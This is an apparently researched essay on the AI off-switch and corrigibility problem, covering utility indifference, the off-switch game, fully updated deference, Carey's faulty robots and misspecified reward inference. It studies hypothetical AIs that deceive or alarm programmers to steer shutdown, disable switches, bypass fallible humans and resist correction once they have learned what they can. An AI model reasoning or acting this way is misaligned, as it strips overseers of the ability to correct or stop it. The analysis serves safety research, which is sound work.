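The simplest combination rewards the agent according to U_N if nobody presses the button, and gives it a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 and there is an even chance of a press. The agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent by deceiving the programmers, but the effort reduces the value of its work by 1. Honesty is then worth 5 + 0.5c and deception 8.1 + 0.1c, so the agent deceives them whenever c is below 7.75. If it can instead give up 1 unit of work to alarm the programmers, which raises the chance of a press to 90 per cent, it does so whenever c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds like these exist in general. As manipulation takes less away from the agent's work, the safe range between the thresholds in this example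 shrinks towards the single value of 10, and a real agent's prospects would keep changing while it ran.

Their next attempt, *utility indifference*, adjusts the payment automatically. If someone presses the button, the agent gets U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action a₁:

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid \text{no press};a_1]-E[U_S\mid \text{press};a_1].$$

The agent now expects the same reward whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any reward to make a press more or less likely. Unfortunately, it also won't give up any reward to make sure the heavy machinery it builds stops when someone presses the button.

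Indifference can also give the agent a reason to have the button pressed, because the agent rates each plan as if the button will stay unpressed. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, or 5 on average. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the plan looks worth 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement.

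Soares and colleagues also considered making the agent uncertain about its utility function, and rejected the idea in two paragraphs. In their example, programmers tell a machine to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The programmers assume that if the machine does something alarming, they can simply tell it that they are dissatisfied. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it cannot learn that satisfaction was the wrong thing to maximise.

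### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the off-switch paper grew partly out of work by Soares and colleagues and partly out of Russell's discussions of AI risk with other researchers. The objection that people can turn a system off kept coming up, and the reply that the system would have an incentive to prevent this wasn't getting through. Russell puts that reply as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The paper presents it as a game simple enough to explain to non-technical friends. When asked whether the paper had convinced its intended audience, Hadfield-Menell said "Not really", because they had moved on to other concerns.

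The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can *defer*, which means proposing the action to the human and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

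A rational human lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0, so deferring brings U when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The three options are worth

$$\text{act}: E[U],\qquad \text{off}: 0,\qquad \text{defer}: E[\max(U,0)].$$

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so deferring is never worse than either alternative. The gain over the better of the two is

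$$\Delta=\min\{\Pr(U>0)\,E[U\mid U>0],\;\Pr(U<0)\,E[-U\mid U<0]\}.$$

The term with U > 0 is the benefit of actions that turn out to be good, which the robot gains by deferring instead of switching itself off. The term with U < 0 is the harm that the human prevents, which the robot avoids by deferring instead of acting at once. This is Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper. If the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative, Δ is greater than zero and the robot strictly prefers to leave the switch working.

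The human's decision carries information about U, and free information can't make a good decision-maker worse off. A CIRL robot pays attention to a person's choice of ingredients for the same reason. The gain from deferring can be tiny, though. If the robot's belief about U is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the gain is about 0.40 when the mean is 0, 0.083 when it is 1, and 0.0085 when it is 2.

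The robot has no incentive to wait if the human's decision is independent of U. Suppose that lightning, rather than a person, might hit the switch, and that the action goes ahead with probability q whatever its value. Waiting is then worth q·E[U], which is never better than the larger of E[U] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the results of Soares and colleagues, who could at best get an agent that was indifferent to being switched off. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell attributed the difference to the two models' assumptions about learning. The earlier model has no human whose behaviour could give the agent more information about utility.

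### When the human makes mistakes

A rational human is a strong assumption, and a simple example shows how much depends on it. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, and −10 otherwise. The human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whichever kind of action it is. Acting at once is worth

$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10.$$

If the robot defers, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one slips through with probability ε. Deferring is therefore worth

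$$10p(1-\varepsilon)-10(1-p)\varepsilon=10(p-\varepsilon).$$

Subtracting the first value from the second gives 10(1 − p − ε), so the robot defers only if ε is below 1 − p.

| Robot's confidence p | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Largest human error rate at which the robot still defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
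| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

The robot is wrong to act with probability 1 − p, so it hands over the decision only if the human is less likely than that to be wrong. At p = 1, it tolerates no human error. Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper covers this case. A robot that is certain of U is willing to wait for a perfectly rational human, but it won't wait for a less rational one when the action is good.

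Sometimes we would want a robot not to accept correction. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell told Filan that an adult passenger who has to stop what they are doing and work out how to drive may well make a worse decision than the car's best guess.

The robot defers more readily when a mistake would be worse. If a bad action is worth −500 instead of −10, a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good still expects to gain by acting, but it now prefers to defer to a human who is wrong up to about a third of the time. This protection depends on the robot knowing how bad a mistake would be, which is part of knowing the reward function.

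Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving kind of human, the Boltzmann-rational one, who is less likely to err when more is at stake. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead, its slope π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to that value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human decides by tossing a coin, the slope is zero and the robot loses |μ|/2 on average by waiting. More uncertainty gives the first term more weight, and a human who responds better to U makes it larger. A large |μ|, meaning the robot is confident in its own guess, reduces its incentive to defer.

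Later analyses found a similar balance. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too sure of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to allow shutdown, and one that is too unsure is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's message as a signal from which the robot estimates utilities. In that model, the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not sufficient, because in the table above a robot at p = 0.9 is uncertain and still bypasses a human who errs 15 per cent of the time.

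Designers can make a robot more obedient by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this can also make it less useful. Suppose a robot is right to be 99 per cent sure that its action is good, and its human errs 5 per cent of the time. If the designer makes it only 90 per cent sure, it will defer to the human, and its average payoff will fall from 9.8 to 9.4. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that the loss from extra uncertainty grew as the robot had more actions to choose from. This is a problem because the systems that people would most want to be able to stop are likely to have the most options.

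The opposite mistake, overconfidence, is more worrying. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that each action in a group is good, when only 60 per cent of them are, and the same human is available to check them. It acts without asking and earns 2 on average, when deferring would have earned 5.5. Filan called the robot's policy *calculated deference* and said it made him a bit nervous, because the calculation could go wrong and some mistakes can't be undone. Hadfield-Menell answered that it depends on how well the designers have identified what matters to the decision. If they have done this badly, they should want the robot to defer without calculating, at least for a long initial period.

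### Learning first and acting later

The game ends after one decision, and the robot can learn about U only by letting the human reach the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation in their conclusion. They write that a robot with another source of information might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, is the best-known proponent of the view that this option defeats the whole approach. The standard version of the argument is *Problem of fully updated deference*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment. The page begins with a quite generous statement of the case for deference.

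An AI thinks one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ or U₃, is right, and at first gives each a probability of one third. No outcome is close to the best under all three. The AI also believes that humans tend to pursue whichever goal is right. If U₂ is right, humans left to themselves will reach an outcome v₂ that is fairly good under U₂, and the same holds for U₁ and U₃.

The AI begins to favour U₁ and acts on it. Then it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that U₁ must be wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50 per cent each. It could

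- carry on with U₁,
- switch to U₂,
- switch to U₃,
- maximise the average of U₂ and U₃, or
- shut down and let the humans pursue their own goal.

Write u_Δ for the outcome that the AI would reach by maximising the average. It prefers to shut down if

$$\tfrac12U_2(u_\Delta)+\tfrac12U_3(u_\Delta)<\tfrac12U_2(v_2)+\tfrac12U_3(v_3).$$

Suppose the AI could score 100 under either of two candidate reward functions if it knew which was right, but the best compromise scores only 50. If humans would score 60 under the right function, the AI should let them shut it down. It can consider them much less capable than itself and still defer, because they know which function is right. The case for deferring is stronger when there are more candidate functions. With ten very different functions, a compromise might score only 10 on average, so the AI should defer even if humans would score only slightly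 more than 10.

Arbital then adds a sixth option, in which the AI avoids shutdown, gathers as much evidence as it can about the right function, and maximises the function it settles on. If it finds out which function is right, it scores 100. If it picks the right one only 70 per cent of the time and scores nothing otherwise, it averages 70, which is still more than the 60 it expects from the humans. An AI that has *fully updated* in this way has no further reason to defer.

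The off-switch game can also model this option. Suppose the robot disables the switch and consults another source, perhaps records of the person's past choices, that gives the wrong answer with probability δ. If the robot acts only when the source indicates that it should, it earns 10(p − δ), by the same calculation as before. With p = 0.6, the robot earns 5 by deferring to a human who errs 10 per cent of the time, and 5.8 by using a source that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. It should therefore bypass the human if using the other source reduces its reward by less than 0.8. The robot would have no such reason to bypass a human who never errs, but in Arbital's example the AI bypasses even perfectly informed humans, because they are less able than the AI to pursue the right goal.

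The score of 60 may be too low, since people who shut down an AI would probably build a better one and use its help. That makes shutting down more attractive to the AI if it expects the replacement to score well on the right function. But Arbital's argument also covers the case where human goals only loosely match the AI's candidate functions. A more powerful replacement would then pursue the human goals further, which could lower the scores on the present AI's candidates.

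### Why future learning matters now

Arbital argues that an AI that can plan ahead will resist being switched off even before it has finished learning. In the numerical example, the AI doesn't yet know whether U₂ or U₃ is right, and if it had to act today it could do no better than 50. But staying switched on is already worth 100 to it, because that is what it expects to achieve after learning which one is right.

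The AI only has to expect that it will know more later and be able to use that knowledge. It doesn't have to predict which function it will end up with. Arbital adds that if we can foresee that the AI will eventually want to run things without human interference, a sufficiently advanced AI can foresee it too, and will act accordingly. Reasoning somewhat below human level might be enough to foresee it.

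A robot may start resisting correction while it is still far from certain about the reward. The protection that uncertainty gives lasts longest in systems that don't plan far ahead, have no good way to learn without their operators, or can't interfere with the off switch. That protection would then depend on those limits, and engineers usually try to remove at least the first two.

### Why permanent uncertainty doesn't help

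Could designers give the AI some uncertainty that it can never resolve? Suppose that after gathering all the evidence it can, it still gives U₂ a probability of 0.7 and U₃ a probability of 0.3. Since nothing will change these numbers, it does best to maximise

$$0.7\,U_2+0.3\,U_3.$$

This is a single, fixed utility function, and the AI has the same reasons to protect it as it would have to protect any other. The same is true of the robot in Theorem 2 of the CIRL paper once its learning phase ends.

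Arbital also considers an AI that believes it can't learn the right function by watching people. This belief conflicts with the AI's reason for deferring, because if people act differently depending on which function is right, the AI can learn from what they do. If people would do the same thing in every case, and the result is fairly good under every remaining candidate, the AI can probably find something even better under all of them without shutting down.

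People usually want an off switch because they fear that they have given the AI the wrong set of candidate rewards, or the wrong rule for learning which one is right. If the AI's learning will lead it to a target far from what people really value, it will resist shutdown in order to pursue that target. It will also resist attempts to change its learning rule, because a new rule would lead it to a different target. The drugging machine has the same problem, except that its mistake is in the goal rather than in the method of finding the goal.

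People would like the AI to believe that its reasoning about its own goal will go wrong even after it takes this warning into account. Arbital compares this to *Death in Damascus*, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever city you choose. Some decision theories can represent that situation, but Arbital leaves open whether any of them could produce an AI that accepts shutdown.

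### Is it bad for the robot to stop deferring?

Some defenders of assistance games answer that Arbital's example is a problem because the AI has a bad prior. Its three functions may not include the one that describes what the humans really value. If they do include it, and the AI correctly understands how human behaviour depends on it, the AI will refuse to shut down only when it expects refusing to be better by the humans' own standards. Similarly, parents don't leave their child alone just because the child shouts at them to go away, and most of us think the child is better off for it.

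They also point out that a well-designed AI would be very patient. If it expects to have a billion years to do good, a thousand years of learning takes only a millionth of that time. The learning is worthwhile if it has even slightly more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the good the AI does. An AI with a sound model would therefore settle big questions, such as whether people mind being killed, long before it did anything drastic.

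This reply seems right if the AI's model is correct. Arbital concedes that if we knew how to specify a prior that would reliably lead to V, we could let the AI improve itself at any speed. But patience helps only with questions that the AI's model treats as open. The drugging machine could study opiates for a thousand years and still maximise satisfaction, because its model doesn't include the possibility that satisfaction is the wrong thing to maximise.

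The switch was supposed to help people who are not sure that they have specified the model correctly. A proof that deference ends harmlessly when the model is correct doesn't cover the case they are worried about, in which the model is wrong. The reply does make the objection more precise, though, because it shows that the danger depends on where the AI's learning ends up rather than on learning as such.

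A commenter on the LessWrong post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* doesn't find fully updated deference very compelling, but agrees that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is still something to learn about it. That uncertainty could still be useful if the learning takes a long time. An AI might accept correction for long enough to help people work out a better method, or researchers might improve their models of human values as fast as AI improves. But both possibilities depend on having enough time, and an AI that plans ahead shortens the time available.

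### Russell and Yudkowsky's exchange

Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains the dispute and includes a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Because it is uncertain about the colour, its makers hope it will let them switch it off. Instead, it asks them for their favourite colour, kills everyone, and makes paperclips in that colour.

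Russell objected that an AI could be certain of such a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out everything except coloured paperclips. He argued that it should start with a weak prior and converge gradually, and that in the meantime it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Yudkowsky replied that the AI doesn't have to become certain. It stops exploring when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth the trouble, and it can predict when that will happen and defend itself in advance.

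Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here, because the mathematics doesn't require the AI to be certain. The AI that was stuck at 70 and 30 per cent is still uncertain, but it can't learn any more by asking.

Russell also argued from the off-switch game itself. He wrote that the AI will announce its plan, whatever it is, and let the human decide, unless it is already certain what the human will say. If the plan is to do nothing and keep observing, the AI can ask about that too, and if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about.

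The claim that the AI will always ask is true if the human is rational. It fails for fallible humans in the worked example, because a robot that is 95 per cent sure has no reason to consult anyone who is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. The AI in Arbital's argument also plans to keep observing *and then* maximise the result, which is harmless only if the result is good.

An AI whose candidate reward functions are all wrong will still expect that longer plan to turn out well under every one of them, because it will first find out which is right. It therefore expects any rational human to approve, and expects to learn nothing by asking. If the programmers say no, it will probably conclude that they are confused, because its model rules out a rational person refusing. A human whose goal is quite different from every candidate could rationally refuse, but the AI gives that explanation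 a probability of zero.

Russell's strongest point may be that the AI's target can be slightly wrong without causing disaster. If the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1 per cent different, and maximising that one gives people at least 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had, they would still do far better than they could without the AI. Yudkowsky expects that, for any rule anyone now knows how to write down, the average utility function under the AI's final belief would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

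They disagree about how errors in a utility function turn into losses. Russell's 0.1 per cent is an error in the outcome, so it directly implies a small loss. But two utility functions can also match on 99.9 per cent of ordinary choices and differ completely on what a very powerful AI should do. Neither gave a calculation to show which kind of error is more likely, and the off-switch game can't settle the question because its robot judges only a single action.

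### If preferences change, or the robot isn't fully rational

Filan raised a version of the objection with Hadfield-Menell in 2021. He said that a robot that learns from human behaviour will at some point have learned all it can, and then it seems to be back in the situation that Soares and colleagues described. Hadfield-Menell answered that this needn't happen if preferences can drift.

The ±10 example can test this. Suppose the robot has just learned for certain that an action is good, but each day there is a 5 per cent chance that the person's preference reverses. If the robot makes no further observations, its confidence on day t is

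$$p_t=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(0.9)^t.$$

After one day the robot will defer to someone with an error rate below 5 per cent, and after ten days to someone with a rate below about 33 per cent. Drift in preferences therefore restores the incentive to defer, but only by giving the robot something new to learn, which it could also learn by disabling the switch and watching the person. The designers also have to include the drift in the model, because a robot that treats preferences as fixed will not become less confident over time.

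Hadfield-Menell seemed to put more weight on a different answer. He agreed that a robot that had set up its inference correctly and really had removed its uncertainty would arguably not need an off switch. He took results like these as a sign that it is probably a mistake to build systems that approach fully rational behaviour. The field has concentrated on achieving goals because that was the part of intelligence it was worst at in the 1960s and 1970s. He thinks managing goals may matter just as much.

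This avoids the objection, because Arbital's argument applies to agents that maximise expected utility and foresee their own learning. But it also gives up the assumption that made deference provable, since Theorem 1 is about a robot that chooses the option with the highest expected value. Hadfield-Menell didn't offer a replacement theorem for systems that manage goals in some other way. Soares and colleagues had similarly suggested that a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation, but they didn't know what should replace it.

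### What both sides accept

Alexander didn't feel able to settle the dispute, but he thought it came down to whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. Russell's argument makes sense if this couldn't happen, and Yudkowsky's does if it could. Alexander seems to be right, and the two sides agree about more than the tone of their exchange suggests.

Both sides accept that an AI whose learning leads to the right target doesn't need an off switch. Yudkowsky calls such an AI an aligned *sovereign*, one that people could safely leave in charge, and Hadfield-Menell said much the same about a robot that had truly resolved its uncertainty. Both sides also accept that an AI with a fixed and wrong target will resist correction. Russell calls this a basic idea that the objection merely repeats. Theorem 1 remains true of the game it describes, and nobody in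 the dispute has found an error in it.

Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about which situation we are likely to be in, and so about how much safety uncertainty can provide. Russell told Alexander that learning human values is much more tractable than writing them down. He compared learning them to writing a square-root algorithm and proving it correct, rather than guessing the square root of an enormous number. Yudkowsky agreed that this is progress towards an AI with the right goals, but denied that it is progress towards one that people can switch off. He argued that if people get a single line of the learning rule wrong, the AI will prevent them from fixing it.

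On that narrower question, Yudkowsky's argument is hard to escape for an AI that maximises expected utility, plans ahead and can learn without its off switch. Its willingness to accept correction depends on the same model of human values that people would be trying to correct. A person reaching for the switch can change the AI's mind if the mistake concerns something it still considers uncertain, but if the mistake is in an assumption it takes for granted, the AI will see the attempt as a human error.

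## What happens when the robot's model of human values is wrong?

Bayes' rule can correct a poor prior, but not one that gives the truth zero probability, as Filan pointed out. A model that leaves out the truth is *misspecified*, and a robot that relies on it can become more confident in something false as it sees more evidence. The error can lie in Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, or in the robot's model of how people behave.

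### A bad prior and a missing hypothesis

Suppose a robot clears one batch of papers off a desk in each round, and the owner can object. The robot considers two hypotheses, that the owner wants a clear desk and objects by mistake in 10 per cent of rounds, or that the owner disapproves and objects in 90 per cent. Each objection multiplies by 9 the odds that the owner disapproves, and each round without an objection divides them by 9.

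If "disapproves" is true but the robot starts out a million to one against it, nine objections in ten rounds multiply the odds by 9⁸, or about 43 million, so the robot then favors the truth by about 43 to 1. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) relies on a general version of this result, in which the robot's average estimate of θ converges on the true value if the prior gave that value any weight.

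Now suppose the owner wants to keep anything with handwriting on it, which turns up in three batches out of ten, and the robot has no feature for handwriting. The owner objects to those three batches. If the robot started with even odds, it now has

$$\frac{P(\text{approves}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{disapproves}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{0.1^3\cdot 0.9^7}{0.9^3\cdot 0.1^7}=9^4=6{,}561.$$

If the owner objects again in the next round, the odds are still 729 to 1 for "approves", so the robot carries on. After 100 rounds with 30 objections, the odds are about 10³⁸ to 1. The robot comes to believe whichever hypothesis better predicts the owner's behaviour, which here is "approves", even though both hypotheses are false. If a cleared batch is worth 1 to the owner and a lost batch of handwritten notes is worth −10, the robot becomes more certain that it is helping while doing an average of 2.3 units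 of harm per round.

A statistician would notice that something was wrong, because 30 objections in 100 rounds is nearly seven standard deviations more than "approves" predicts (about 10, with a standard deviation of 3). But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the robot needs a separate test to find out that neither fits.

### Carey's faulty robots

The proof that an uncertain robot will leave its off switch alone assumes that the robot's model is correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked out what can happen when a programmer has made a mistake.

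A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an action, but the robot makes the choice. In 90 per cent of cases the robot has the right reward function. In the other 10 per cent a sign error makes it value the risky action at 2 + 52θ, and it doesn't consider that its function might be wrong.

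The faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth at least 2, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. In 5 per cent of all cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. Even with the best possible recommendations, the human averages −1.05, compared with 1.5 if the robot were never faulty. Carey then added safeguards and checked each time whether the human could get a positive average.

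| Safeguard | What the faulty robot does when θ = 1 | Can the human get a positive average? |
|---|---|---|
| An off switch that the robot may ignore | Ignores it | No |
| Hard-coded obedience to the switch | Shuts down | Yes, for example 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the switch | Takes the detour | No |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot with no fault | No, the average is 0 |
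| Compensation for shutting down, when the detour involves a small loss | Lets the human stop it | Yes |
| Compensation for shutting down, when the detour brings a small gain | Takes the detour | No |

In the last two rows, Carey uses a simple version of the utility indifference that Soares and colleagues studied, and calculates the compensating reward only once the robot has reached the switch. Whether this works depends on small incentives. For example, the robot would avoid the switch if it could gain even slightly by using the switch's parts for something else.

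The faulty robot learns nothing from an order to take the safe action. Its reward function rates the risky action higher for both values of θ, so the robot concludes that the order was a slip, which is equally likely under either value. Suppose instead that the robot had been 90 per cent sure of its faulty function and 10 per cent sure of the correct one. If the human gives a random order once in a hundred times, a single order to take the safe action would make the robot about 91 per cent sure that the correct function applies and that θ is 1, so it would obey.

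Carey chose the numbers to illustrate the point, and the 10 per cent is not an estimate of how often programmers make such errors. Carey argues separately that errors are likely, because nobody can do exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values. Designers will have to use many approximations, and any of them could contain a bug. Carey therefore thinks the existing theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". The paper proposes a small module, simple enough to verify, that can stop the system even if its reward function and prior are wrong. The rest of the system would need a slight incentive to keep the module in place. Carey thinks this is feasible within the CIRL framework, but doesn't present a design.

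### Missing features and superfluous ones

Leaving out handwriting is a less dramatic mistake than reversing a sign, but probably a more common one. Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error. In each round of their model, a human gives the robot an order. The robot uses the orders to estimate θ and decides whether to obey. It has ten possible actions, each with ten randomly drawn features, and the human is Boltzmann-rational. The researchers recorded how often the robot obeyed and its *autonomy advantage*, which is how much more reward it earned than a robot that always obeys.

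With a correct model, the best robot never does worse than one that always obeys, because it can override the human's mistakes. Its advantage over the obedient robot eventually becomes largest with the least rational humans, although it learns from them more slowly. Milli and colleagues then gave the robot's model the wrong number of features. When features were missing, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could earn less than one that always obeyed. When the model had extra features, the robot obeyed more than one with the correct model, and it still eventually reached the full advantage.

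The robot will follow an order only if some setting of the feature weights θ in its model makes that order the best one. Suppose it can be ordered to take any of ten actions. If its model has a single feature, only the actions with the most or the least of that feature can be best, so the robot would treat orders to take the other eight as mistakes. If the model has ten features drawn at random, almost every action is best for some θ. The robot can also learn to give an unnecessary feature a weight near zero, but it can't learn a weight for a feature missing from its model. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

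A wrong value for λ, the human's level of rationality, may do less damage. Doubling every weight in θ and halving λ gives the same predictions, so a robot that picks the θ under which the orders are most probable will act the same way whatever λ it assumes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats a wrong noise level as only rescaling the reward. A fully Bayesian robot lacks this protection, because λ determines how much weight it gives the orders relative to its prior. Milli and colleagues conclude that the theoretically optimal robot may be less robust than an approximation.

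"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also proposes a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds. In each round, it finds the reward parameters θ that best explain that one order, and checks whether it would have followed the order if it had used those parameters. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something, and it obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

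Carey found a mistake that testing the robot's predictions of the human's actions can't catch. Suppose the robot's software records two different actions as the same one, and the robot performs the worse one whenever it tries to perform that action. If the human always picks the better one, the robot predicts the human perfectly and passes the test, but then does the wrong thing in every later round. For example, if the better action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

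### Wrong about how people act

Even if Θ contains the right reward, a robot can fail to learn it because its model of human behavior is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describe three things that inverse reinforcement learning can get wrong about a person: the actions available to them, the information they have, and their long-term plans. For example, if someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, a robot that assumes they knew will conclude that they wanted a walk.

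In the main example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. After six days, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality therefore assigns a very high probability to Alice hardly caring about the task. When she finally does it, the algorithm treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares ends up only slightly above where it started. A second algorithm allows for Alice giving too much weight to the present, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

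Better predictions don't necessarily lead to the right values. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99 per cent of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if it is slightly wrong about how the person works towards the goal, it may predict fewer actions correctly than the false model. The false model fails when a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that the person will go on with the boring work.

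A robot that is wrong about which options a person had can even infer the opposite of what they value. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge a cheaper package on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this learns that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is, under their true reward, the worst of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite reward. The paper also finds that some such errors are much less harmful than others, so designers could lean towards the safer ones.

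### Can behaviour separate values from mistakes?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone doesn't contain enough information for a robot to learn people's biases along with their values. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and so includes all of the person's biases. The robot sees only the policy π = p(R).

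Consider someone who always makes coffee and never tea. They may like coffee and choose well, or hate coffee and always choose what they like least. They may also want nothing at all and make coffee out of habit. All three explanations fit perfectly, and the second is an example of a general rule:

$$p(R)=(-p)(-R)=\pi,$$

where −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. In fact, every reward function fits every policy, since the planner might ignore the reward altogether. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever the robot does, there is some possible reward function for which its loss is at least half of the worst loss that any policy could cause.

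Scientists usually choose among competing hypotheses by preferring simple ones, but that doesn't identify a person's values here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy and takes only one more short step, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But a few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a degenerate explanation, such as "the person wants nothing and follows this policy", which is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs, so an explanation that gives a person the exact opposite of their values is also about as simple as the correct one.

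Both results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could give the right answer the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is only a conjecture, but the result about reversed values doesn't depend on it.

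More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the robot knows what the person would do in every situation. Steinhardt and Evans make a similar point with Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour very well, and so does the theory that he is addicted and in denial. Most of us still wouldn't want an AI assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

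To choose between such theories, a robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, assumptions about values or rationality that nobody can derive from behaviour. Noisy rationality is one, but it is too strong because people make systematic mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans discuss another possible assumption, that people's choices reflect their values better when they have thought longer, consulted experts or tried out the options. A third is that people are roughly right about when others are being irrational, since their judgements of each other often agree.

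A robot could also look at how someone reaches a decision. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites. If the player were a computer program, we could check whether it predicts the winner from the cards or from the opponent's manner, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest. With a human player, we would first have to work out what the states of her brain mean.

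CIRL avoids the theorem because its solution fixes the human's planner in advance, by assuming that the human plays their part of the optimal pair. This assumption is also normative, and it is demanding. The theorem doesn't rule out machines learning what people want, since people can infer this about each other. But it means designers can't rely on data alone. They must also judge what counts as a mistake, and if they judge wrongly, the robot's observations won't reveal the error.

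### How much harm does a small error do?

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that if a slight error in the model can lead to a large error in the reward, the problem "may be practically insurmountable".

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that, in problems with continuous actions, however closely the robot's model is required to match the human's real behaviour, there is a possible human who meets that requirement but whose θ the robot gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the maximum. The proof constructs this human by altering their behaviour at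 exactly the actions the robot happens to observe, and a real person's behaviour is unlikely to differ from the model in just those places.

The optimistic result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must not make them switch back. The expected squared error in the robot's estimate θ̃ is then at most proportional to the average error in its model of the human:

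$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;E_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{real behaviour}\,\Vert\,\text{assumed behaviour})\big].$$

Here D_KL is the KL divergence, the average is over the states the human visits, and the constant c comes from the log-concavity condition. Halving the error in the model halves the bound.

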